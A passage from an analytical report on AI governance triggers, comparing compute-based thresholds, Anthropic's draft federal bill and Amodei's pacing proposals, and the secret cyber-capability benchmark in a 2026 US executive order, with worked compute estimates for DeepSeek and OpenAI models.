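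Anthropic writes that the framework covers models "when they have strong enough capabilities to pose catastrophic risks", but its two conditions use compute and money as stand-ins for capability. Anthropic adds that a capability threshold may make sense later, as dangerous models become cheaper to train. It would have a government agency review the criteria at least once a year. Anthropic assigns its own safety levels by capability but prefers compute for a law, probably because, as it says elsewhere in the framework, a mature industry of independent evaluators doesn't yet exist.

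Capabilities matter once a developer is covered. It must publish a new system card when it releases a model that is materially more capable than its earlier ones in any of four areas: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. It must also produce a risk report covering all its models every six months, which an independent evaluator must review. Anthropic also lists ways to give the government power to block a model. In one, an agency could block a model if the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe even with the safeguards working.

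### The draft bill

Anthropic then turned the framework into a draft bill and showed it to a few congressional offices, Politico reported on 16 October 2026. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* says the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of a disaster that caused more than $1 billion in damage or killed or seriously injured more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The list leaves out automated research, the fourth area in the framework.

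Under the bill, only the Commerce Department could act to suspend a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

This trigger is based on expected harm and is very hard to meet. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, points out that no incident the leading labs have recently disclosed caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The bill's test concerns future harm, so this doesn't prove that the power would go unused. But it is hard to show that harm is "imminent" when someone might misuse a capability at an unknown date. A model could give substantial help with a bioweapon for years without anyone being able to identify an impending attack.

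The bill would also override some state laws. In June, Anthropic had written that Congress shouldn't do this without a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading labs had offered, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. In comments reproduced in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, on the blog thezvi, he objected mainly that the draft had almost no rulemaking powers and a weaker emergency shutdown power. He allowed that a safety-minded author might limit these powers for fear that a president would use them against a company he disliked. The post itself was harsher, accusing Anthropic of trading away state laws for some transparency and little enforcement.

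Within days, Anthropic agreed to revise the text, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said in a statement quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the company wanted to leave states a clearer role, for example in setting standards for evaluators. He said the blocking power was meant to stop models with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards. That description is close to the framework's wording and considerably broader than "imminent".

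### Is 10²⁵ FLOP still the frontier?

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued instead that the draft was too broad. In a 17 October post, excerpted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he asked whether 10²⁵ FLOP was still the frontier. He wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as drafted it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

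Later coverage linked Sacks's objection to an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on 30 November. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) dates similar remarks to that day and adds that leading models now take about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold. It doesn't name the text that contains the 10²⁵ threshold. That threshold is in Anthropic's June framework, and Sacks's October post was about the draft bill.

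Sacks is right about the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. GPT-4 passed it in 2023, and a run of that size now costs about $10 million at Grok 4's estimated cost per operation. A threshold that low no longer identifies the frontier. If it were the only condition, it would burden many small developers, while the largest companies could easily absorb the cost.

In the framework, compute isn't the only condition. A startup that earns less than $500 million from AI and spends less than $1 billion on research is outside the rules however much compute it uses. The financial tests do more than the compute test to determine which companies are covered, and Sacks's complaint is much weaker against a law that keeps both. His word "eventually" is still partly justified, because "AI-derived revenue" is a loose phrase. A software company that adds an AI assistant to all its products might have to count most of its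 sales as AI revenue. If it also trained a $10 million model, it would be in the same class as OpenAI. Congress could address this by defining the revenue more tightly or raising the compute threshold to 10²⁶, though a higher threshold would bring back the disputes over models close to it.

### Amodei's proposals of 30 November 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and "pacing the frontier". The last two are capability triggers and go well beyond the draft bill.

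Common Dreams (2026) reports that the speed limit could be a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor. The trigger is relative, because it depends on the new model being more capable than the last. The Greek trade publication Infocom describes the pacing rule as a power to block training or deployment when a model's capabilities pass set limits and its safeguards haven't kept up. The rule follows the logic of Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, including the pause that the company dropped in February, but the government would enforce it on every company. That would remove Anthropic's main reason for dropping the pause, which was that careless rivals would carry on.

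Risk assessments would cover internal training and use as well as commercial release. Amodei presents the five elements as a minimum and opposes broad limits on state law, as thezvi notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

Anthropic has begun to apply parts of the outline to itself. It plans to try waiting 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model in research on future models, far less time than Amodei wants the law to require. It has also moved pre-training of its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment.

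Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, told TechCrunch that the waiting periods were too short and that nothing in the proposals would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. A 90-day wait would slow a company that could otherwise use a new model immediately, but it wouldn't limit how much more capable each generation is than the last. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argued that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become, so judging models case by case would let companies continue dangerous work with official approval. Their criticism applies to any capability trigger that starts by assuming a model is safe. It has less force if the developer must rule out the danger, as Anthropic required of itself in 2024, though a regulator could still accept a bad argument.

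Bullock called the essay very good but doubted that Anthropic would act on it. He wrote that the only federal bill the company had backed contained none of what Amodei was now proposing, and suggested that someone write the strong version and see whether Anthropic supports it. Amodei says that passing as much of the outline as possible will be one of his top priorities. He may soon have the chance. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January and that their leaders have called for a bill. They would still need the signature of a president who has dismissed calls for regulation, or enough votes to override his veto.

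## The US order of June 2026: a secret capability test

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, has a trigger based on a model's hacking ability. Both the test and the threshold are secret. The triggers in the state laws and the bills in Congress are public, so companies can look up the thresholds and critics can dispute them. Under the order, a model above the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government invites its developer to hand it over for inspection before releasing it.

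### What the order contains

Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave two jobs to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic spy agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. Within 60 days, they had to (1) develop a "classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities, with a threshold for covered models, and (2) design a voluntary framework with AI developers.

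Under the framework, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model still under development is a covered frontier model
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- help the government choose those partners, which get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure

The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public could wait longer. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that the May draft of the order allowed up to 90 days and that some people in the industry had pushed for 14.

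The executive branch sets the threshold, though it isn't entirely clear which official or agency does so. The agencies develop the process together, but the order leaves "such a determination" to the Director of the NSA, who must consult other officials. Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), takes this to mean that the director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Senator Ted Budd, in the U.S. Senate's *CAISI Letter* (2026), instead says the agencies set the threshold and the director decides when to share results with developers.

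The order sets no compute threshold and defines a covered frontier model only by reference to the secret benchmark. The NSA might privately use compute to decide which models to test first, but the order doesn't direct it to.

Section 3(c) rules out using that section to require a licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. The government could still block a model under other laws, for example through the Commerce Department's export controls, because section 5 preserves every power that agencies have under those laws. Section 5 also denies everyone a right to enforce the order in court, so a developer couldn't sue on the basis of section 3(c).

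### Why the government chose hacking ability

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had held back because of its hacking capabilities, prompted the order. In late April, Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reported that the NSA and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had access to the model but that CISA, an agency responsible for defending civilian networks, did not, even though the model might help attackers break into those networks.

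A compute threshold would have suited the government's purpose badly. The government wanted to find models that are good at discovering and exploiting software flaws, partly because criminals could misuse them and partly because defenders could use them. In the same order, Trump told agencies to set up a clearinghouse for finding and patching vulnerabilities, and to help organisations such as rural hospitals and community banks get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. A small model specially trained in security could be very useful to defenders, and very dangerous, even if its training took far less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

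Politics probably played a part too, since Trump had revoked President Biden's order and its compute thresholds. In the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House contrasted Biden's "top-down regulatory approach" with its own cooperation with industry. A voluntary test of one ability fit that position better than a reporting duty for every large model would have.

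### The case for secrecy

The order gives no reason for classifying the benchmark, but there are good reasons to keep the test questions secret. A realistic hacking test might include unpatched software flaws or techniques that the NSA itself uses. Published questions also tend to end up in training data, and a high score may then show only that the model has memorised the answers. Secrecy makes it harder for a developer to game the test, too.

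Secrecy is harder to justify for the threshold than for the test questions. Anthropic publishes the wording of its CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds, and the government could also describe what a covered model can do without releasing the questions. A sentence or two would give away very little, though officials could reasonably worry that a detailed description would tell adversaries which attacks the US thinks AI can carry out.

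According to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), the White House classified the benchmarks and thresholds but not the framework, which covers how companies and the government are meant to work together. The framework hasn't been published either, though there is less reason to keep it secret than the classified material.

### What the secrecy costs

Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, objected that a developer can refuse to hand over its model but can't refuse the label. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes his complaint that "the NSA makes that call through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". The developer may not learn the result, since the agencies share assessments only "as appropriate".

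Planning is difficult because a company can't predict its score on a test it has never seen. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to prepare for the benchmarking and consider whether their release schedules should allow for up to 30 days of government access.

Defenders of the order can point out that a developer may ask about its model during development, and that taking part should delay it by a month at most. This is a decent answer for a company that already works with the government. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the framework, Constantin reports, so they have a fair idea of the procedure, which smaller companies lack. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, adds that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview.

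Liu's main concern is accuracy. If the NSA both sets the standard and applies it, no outside expert can catch its mistakes. She proposes having federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, provide independent assessments. They have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. The agencies would still make the final decision, and the test questions would stay secret. Her proposal would take extra time and money, but it addresses most of the arguments for leaving everything to the NSA.

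The NSA also has its own uses for these models. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported in April that the agency was using Mythos even though its parent department, the Pentagon, had fallen out with Anthropic over a contract. In August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to all the models (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026). An electronic spy agency benefits from seeing the best hacking tools early, so it has a reason to set the threshold low. The order provides for limits on how the government uses the models it receives, but those limits aren't public.

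Meanwhile, public testing has shrunk. Budd wrote to ask about reports that the Commerce Department's testing centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had been told to stop publishing its findings. An Associated Press report from November, which El Comercio carried as *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU*, describes a centre with no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the AP that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people think this could bring the centre more influence and money, but critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress its findings.

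There is also no published way to appeal a designation. On 2 June there was a strong argument that none was needed, because a designation created no duty and its only consequence was an invitation. Events later that month weakened that argument.

### June and July: export controls and a request

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two newer Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says this removed them from public access. Export controls restrict what goes abroad or to foreign nationals, but American customers lost access too, probably because a company can't easily check the nationality of everyone who uses a public chatbot and the only quick way to comply is to shut it off for everyone.

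The end date of the suspension is less certain because published reports give different dates for the return of access. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), dated 26 June, still lists the loss of Fable under the current state of affairs, which suggests that the suspension lasted at least two weeks.

That same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only as a preview for a small group of partners. The company said the government had requested this and that it had told the government who the partners were. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The administration's approval for a broad launch became public 12 days later, on 8 July.

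These actions are easy to run together, but the government didn't take them all under the same power.

| Date in 2026 | Action | Power used |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export controls |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 Sol to a small preview | None announced; OpenAI agreed to a request |
| 8 July | News that the administration has cleared GPT-5.6 Sol for a broad launch | None announced |
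| 3 August | The White House says the testing framework is complete | Executive Order 14409 |

The benchmark and framework weren't due until 1 August, so neither the suspension nor the preview shows how the finished test works. The Congressional Research Service's July briefing, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also treats the Anthropic suspension as a separate approach from the order.

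Critics think the legal distinction makes little practical difference. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the suspension was an implicit threat to every other developer. It says the suspension and the request to OpenAI together amount to a licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation, which is usually friendlier to the administration's views on technology, reached a similar conclusion.

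They have a point about incentives, since a company that has just watched a rival lose a product will hesitate to refuse a "voluntary" request. But OpenAI's decision doesn't prove it was afraid. It was already working with the government and had its own reasons to avoid releasing a dangerous model. The Center for American Progress also accepts that the restrictions on Mythos may have been legitimate. Its stronger objection is that the administration was fighting Anthropic in court at the time over the Pentagon's attempt to label the company a supply-chain risk. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether the government suspended the models because they were dangerous or because it disliked Anthropic.

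Anthropic or its customers might have tested this in court. Dean Ball, whose proposal to regulate companies is described in the previous section, thought the most important legal questions concerned free speech. thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5* quotes him asking who outside the AI companies would have standing to sue. Ball expected the courts to settle these disputes eventually but thought national security arguments would make that difficult.

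### A finished framework that nobody can read

The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete but didn't disclose the metrics or when companies would start using them, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026).

Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration that day (U.S. Senate, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026) to ask what standards it uses to decide that a model is risky enough to restrict, and what legal powers it relies on. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. Separating unclassified and classified material in this way would be sensible for the framework too. MeriTalk quotes their warning that customers may turn to Chinese models if they expect "sudden access disruptions based on a black-box U.S. Government process".

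In August, the White House told major developers that it would exempt open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, from the testing programme, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). The exemption spares open-source developers a procedure they can't read, and it fits the administration's wish to see American open models adopted worldwide. But it is backwards as a safety rule, because published weights can't be recalled, which makes advance warning most valuable for the models the programme leaves out.

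Pressure to publish the framework continued through the autumn. On 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to release it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*). In October two Democratic senators asked how much the industry had influenced it (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). A week later, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether participating companies can also share models with foreign governments.

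By early December the government still doesn't appear to have published the framework or named any covered model. Its public activity has moved to a separate, one-page accord that six companies signed in September. They promised internal controls and outside audits, which don't depend on the secret threshold. On 3 December, officials met the companies to set deadlines, which CNA lists in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026): an internal safety team and an external auditor by the end of 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027.

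The NSA and CISA have also discussed dangerous abilities in public. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) describes a joint statement on 2 December about AI discoveries that weaken some of the encryption in current use. The agencies didn't identify the affected systems, but they said there was no immediate and widespread threat. They could likewise name a covered frontier model without disclosing the test.

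### How it compares with a published compute line

Suppose a company plans to train a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would cost about $300 million at Grok 4's estimated cost per operation. It can tell from its plans that the model will exceed California's 10²⁶ threshold, and from its accounts whether it meets the revenue test, so it can have a safety framework ready before it spends the money. To learn whether the federal order covers the model, it has to wait until there is a model to test and then ask the NSA. That uncertainty is tolerable when the consequence is a 30-day review, but a suspension of the kind Anthropic faced could cost the company most of the model's value. An unpredictable trigger therefore becomes much harder to defend as the consequences grow.

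The secret test should track the danger better than a compute threshold, at least for hacking, and the NSA can raise or lower the test's threshold as attacks and defences change, without the joint resolution that Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would require. But the test covers only cyber capabilities, so it would miss a model that is mediocre at hacking but gives substantial help with a bioweapon. A compute threshold would include that model if its training run was large enough. The Congressional Research Service also warned of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to identify the risks.

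Outsiders can't measure how well the test works because they don't know which models passed and which failed. A compute threshold is cruder, but outsiders can see its errors. Epoch AI can estimate that a model is above 10²⁶ FLOP, and because Anthropic had published the 10²⁵ figure, David Sacks could complain that it no longer marks the frontier. Critics who think the NSA's threshold is too high can't argue this way because the threshold is secret.

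A developer in the EU is also better protected against a mistake, because it can respond before the European Commission rejects its rebuttal. The US order gives developers no similar chance to respond, and section 5 prevents them from claiming a right to one under the order.

Congress may be able to find out more than the developers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats who will chair committees from January have promised to investigate AI companies and the White House's ties to industry. The committees could probably obtain the unclassified framework by subpoena. Members might also see the benchmark in a closed session, but the public would still not know where the threshold is.

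## Models that a compute count puts in the wrong place

People outside the government can look for errors in a published compute threshold, though not in a secret test, if the developer discloses how it trained its model. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that lets anyone download its models, did so in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives both inputs to the formula, 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens.

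6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek-V3's training compute was about a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and 3% of California's. The only legal threshold it passes is the EU's 10²³ FLOP indicator for general-purpose models. Yet DeepSeek reported scores comparable to those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the best closed models at the time. Epoch AI puts GPT-4o at between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so V3 probably used between a fifteenth and a third as much compute as GPT-4o.

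The hardware figures are consistent with this total. DeepSeek used 2.66 million processor-hours for pre-training, on chips that Nvidia rates at about 989 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit arithmetic. At full speed they would have performed about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the formula implies that they ran at about 35% of that rate, which is plausible for a large run. (DeepSeek did much of the work in a faster 8-bit format, so the chips were further from their true limit.)

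### From V3 to R1 for 5% more

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that it had trained to reason at length before answering. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company started from V3's base model and first made an experimental version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone. For each question in mathematics, coding or logic, the model wrote 16 answers. A program checked whether each final answer was correct and in the right format, and gave it a reward. The training algorithm then compared each answer with the others in its group:

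advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Training made answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. DeepSeek gave R1-Zero no human examples of reasoning to copy. Over 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, about 5.3 million answers in all, the model's score on a 2024 mathematics contest for strong American school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average contestant's.

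R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek added training on readable examples and a second round of reinforcement learning for R1. On a set of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, compared with 59.1% for V3 and 75.7% for OpenAI's o1, then a leading reasoning model.

All of this took 147,000 processor-hours, about 5% of what V3 had needed. If the chips ran equally efficiently, R1's total comes to around 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, still far below the EU's threshold. The EU includes reinforcement learning in its count, but this barely changes R1's total, even though that small amount of well-used compute made the model much more capable.

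These scores show that a ranking by compute can put a model well below others that it roughly matches. But they are DeepSeek's own scores, and the company admits that its models may have seen paraphrases of older test questions in training. A good mathematics score also isn't evidence that a model is dangerous. A compute trigger misses R1 only if models about as capable as o1 belong in a higher safety level.

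### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI's own models show a similar mismatch. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5, released in August 2025, was the first GPT model to use less training compute than its immediate predecessor. OpenAI had previously used about 100 times more compute for each whole-numbered generation than for the one before. The publication Transformer calculated that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP for pre-training to continue that trend.

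Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Then they found methods for training models to reason, of the kind DeepSeek used, that made tripling post-training compute help at least as much as tripling pre-training compute. Epoch AI estimates that a developer using these methods could cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In its illustration, a model like GPT-4.5 costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to improve afterwards. With the new methods, a developer could match it by spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training.

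At Grok 4's estimated cost per operation, the first budget buys about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the second about 2 × 10²⁵, so two models with about the same performance would fall on opposite sides of California's threshold. The dollar figures are only illustrative. OpenAI hasn't published either total, and Epoch AI warns that it estimated the tenfold saving from limited data and that the saving varies between benchmarks.

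OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't because reinforcement learning on a larger model needs more experiments and suitable training data, and the company was under pressure from competitors. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

The pattern went beyond OpenAI. According to Epoch AI, most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, or about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have missed most of the best models of that period. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more compute than that but didn't clearly beat its rivals.

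Epoch AI expected this to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could increase reasoning training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, a $2 million budget reaches $200 million in eight months, and cheap gains run out. Epoch AI therefore forecast that GPT-6 would take more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released a GPT-6 model, but outsiders can't check the forecast without an operation count. If reinforcement learning does become as large as pre-training, compute counts that include it should track capability better than they did for R1.

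### Longer answers and smaller copies

Once training ends, the training count stays the same, but a user can still get better results by using more computation on each question. R1-Zero's contest score rose from 77.9% to 86.7% when DeepSeek had it answer each question repeatedly and took the most common answer. Accuracy also jumped, along with the length of the answers, when DeepSeek raised the maximum answer length from about 33,000 tokens to about 66,000 late in training.

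A legal threshold could hardly include this inference compute, because a developer doesn't know in advance how long its customers will run a model. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Existing models can therefore do more work on harder tasks without their legal level changing.

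Distillation lets a developer transfer ability to a model using far fewer operations. DeepSeek fine-tuned six existing open models, ranging from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, on about 800,000 examples, most of them answers with written-out reasoning. Even if every example had been as long as the training allowed and the 32-billion-parameter model had trained on all of them three times, fine-tuning it would have taken only about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP, less than a six-hundredth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

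*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), which reviews models of this kind, notes DeepSeek's report that these copies outperformed small models it trained directly by reinforcement learning. A developer may need a large model to discover a skill, but much less compute to pass it on. DeepSeek also distilled reasoning ability from an R1-series model into the chat version of V3, in a final stage of training that took only 5,000 processor-hours.

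Some efficient models were built without copying another model. Epoch AI notes that Dario Amodei has said Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet without involving a larger or more expensive model. Better data, designs and training methods can also reduce the number of operations a model needs. For example, DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about one in eighteen of them for each token.

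### How quickly a fixed threshold goes out of date

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this steady fall in the compute needed for a given ability the most widely discussed structural threat to compute-based rules. The effect is easy to calculate for a steady rate of improvement:

years until the lower threshold is enough = log(old compute ÷ new compute) ÷ log(yearly efficiency gain)

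Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Efficiency gain per year | Compute needed after one year | Reachable at 10²⁵ FLOP after | Reachable at V3's 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 years | 3.1 years |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 years | 1.9 years |
| 16-fold | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 10 months | 15 months |

The threefold annual rate has the best support of the three rates. Anthropic uses it as an example in its current policy, and a comparison of GPT-4 with DeepSeek-V3 gives a similar figure. V3 came out 21 months later and used about 6.4 times less compute, which is a 2.9-fold gain a year if the two models are equally capable. V3 is probably more capable, so the true gain was probably larger.

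The two faster rates are assumptions, but the shift to reasoning models makes them conceivable. A single tenfold saving on top of steady threefold annual progress averages about 6.5-fold a year over three years, or 16-fold a year if it all falls within about 16 months. Such a jump may never happen again, so it would be wrong to project the highest rate forward for long. A single pair of models can't establish the rate either. Epoch AI estimates Claude 3.5 Sonnet's compute at 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 11 times V3's total, although both models came out in 2024. That implies a gain of more than elevenfold a year, but the two models come from companies with different methods, and the figure for Claude is a rough estimate.

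Computation also gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10²⁶ operations cost about $70 million, and cited a finding that the amount of computation a dollar buys on machine-learning processors doubles every 2.1 years. If efficiency triples each year, the capability in the table needs a tenth of the operations after 2.1 years, and each operation costs half as much. A model that cost $70 million would then cost $3.5 million, which many more people could afford.

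How soon the public can download such a capability depends on how far open-weight models trail the leaders. In a review of 2025, Epoch AI found that open models that can run on a personal computer were so close behind the leaders that frontier capabilities would probably be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. This forecast is based on general performance, and a specialised skill such as designing a virus could spread more slowly. Almost all models small enough to run on a personal computer will fall below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. A model with 32 billion parameters would need 52 trillion training tokens to reach it, three and a half times as many as V3 was trained on.

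A compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations might apply to the first model with a dangerous capability but not to a version released a year later that anyone can run at home. The first model still gives regulators some warning, but they have to use the time to prepare defences or lower the threshold.

### Hooker's case against compute thresholds

The computer scientist Sara Hooker made many of these points in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), before DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-5 existed. She called the thresholds of the time shortsighted and likely to fail. She accepted that larger models had usually been better over the previous decade, but argued that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing fast.

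Her main evidence came from a public leaderboard of open models. In two years, the best score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from 38.59% to 77.15%. More and more large models also ranked below the best small one. Falcon 180B, for instance, scored lower than Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has less than a twentieth as many parameters.

This is weaker evidence against a compute threshold than it looks, because the leaderboard groups models by size. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about as many operations as training a 180-billion-parameter model on 670 billion tokens. Some of the small models were probably good because their developers used a lot of compute to train them. DeepSeek-V3 supports Hooker's case better than most of her own examples, because the surprising thing about it is its low operation count.

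Hooker also doubted that anyone could choose the right compute threshold. Scaling laws, the statistical relationships between compute and performance, reliably predict only a model's loss. Specific abilities can improve erratically or appear suddenly, and researchers often fit these laws to fewer than 100 models. Code generation was an exception and improved fairly predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute. No government had explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ as its threshold.

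She was also concerned that the rules available in 2024 didn't say how to count the compute for a product that passes a question through several models, or for a group of agents that work together. Each model might be below the threshold while the whole system is more capable than any model above it. An operation count also can't distinguish a model with safety training from an otherwise identical one without it.

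For models like V3 that divide their parameters among specialised "experts", Hooker recommended counting the compute of all the experts. If this means every operation performed in training any expert, V3's total stays at 3.3 × 10²⁴. It could also mean treating all 671 billion parameters as active for every token, which would raise the total to 6 × 10²⁵, six times the EU's threshold. That would have moved V3 into the higher class, but only by counting operations that never took place. The EU's later guidelines settle some of these counting questions, but not the one about systems made of several models.

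A single threshold also treats different kinds of model unevenly. A model that handles many languages needs more compute than one that handles only English, so its developer can reach the threshold without having built anything more dangerous. Hooker's point is reasonable, though she had a professional interest in it because at the time she led a research lab at Cohere, an AI company that makes multilingual models. Separate thresholds for each field also cause problems. The Chinese protein model xTrimoPGLM used six times as much compute as President Biden's threshold for biological models, yet it didn't seem clearly riskier than earlier models.

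Hooker proposed ranking each year's models on an index of several measures, including tests for specific dangers, and auditing the top 5% to 10% rather than every model above a fixed number. The EU also uses a relative threshold to define the risk of poverty, which it sets at income below 60% of the median. Hooker's rule would adjust automatically as models improve and give auditors a steady amount of work. But it would select the same share of models whether all of them were harmless or half were dangerous. A developer also couldn't know before training whether its model would rank high enough to be audited, so the rule would be a poor basis for duties that have to start early.

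### Heim and Koessler's defence

Heim and Koessler replied a few weeks later. They agreed with much of Hooker's diagnosis and called compute "a very crude proxy" for risk, but disagreed about what a threshold is for. They thought Hooker had overlooked the practical advantages of compute and misdescribed existing laws, which mostly used compute to decide which developers had to report and test.

Compute is useful as a first filter because developers can calculate it cheaply before training, outsiders can check it, and it tracks capability on average. It is also a single number that means the same thing from year to year, whereas a benchmark goes out of date once models score near its maximum.

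They added that training runs using more compute cost more money. By their estimate, a run of 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million in 2024, so a threshold at that level spared most universities and startups. The EU's Digital Services Act uses a similar filter, requiring risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. User numbers don't measure harm, but they are a reasonable way to choose which platforms to examine.

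Heim and Koessler see better algorithms as a reason to update a threshold rather than abandon it. In their view, the pace of algorithmic progress sets only the maximum speed at which the threshold might have to fall. The threshold can stay where it is or even rise if society learns to defend itself against a capability, or if models turn out to be safer than regulators feared. Heim and Koessler also discussed a threshold that moves automatically, such as one set at a tenth of the compute of the largest model so far. If the largest model is Grok 4, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, that threshold would be 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It would have left out V3, R1 and probably Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so indexing to the largest run doesn't help with efficient models.

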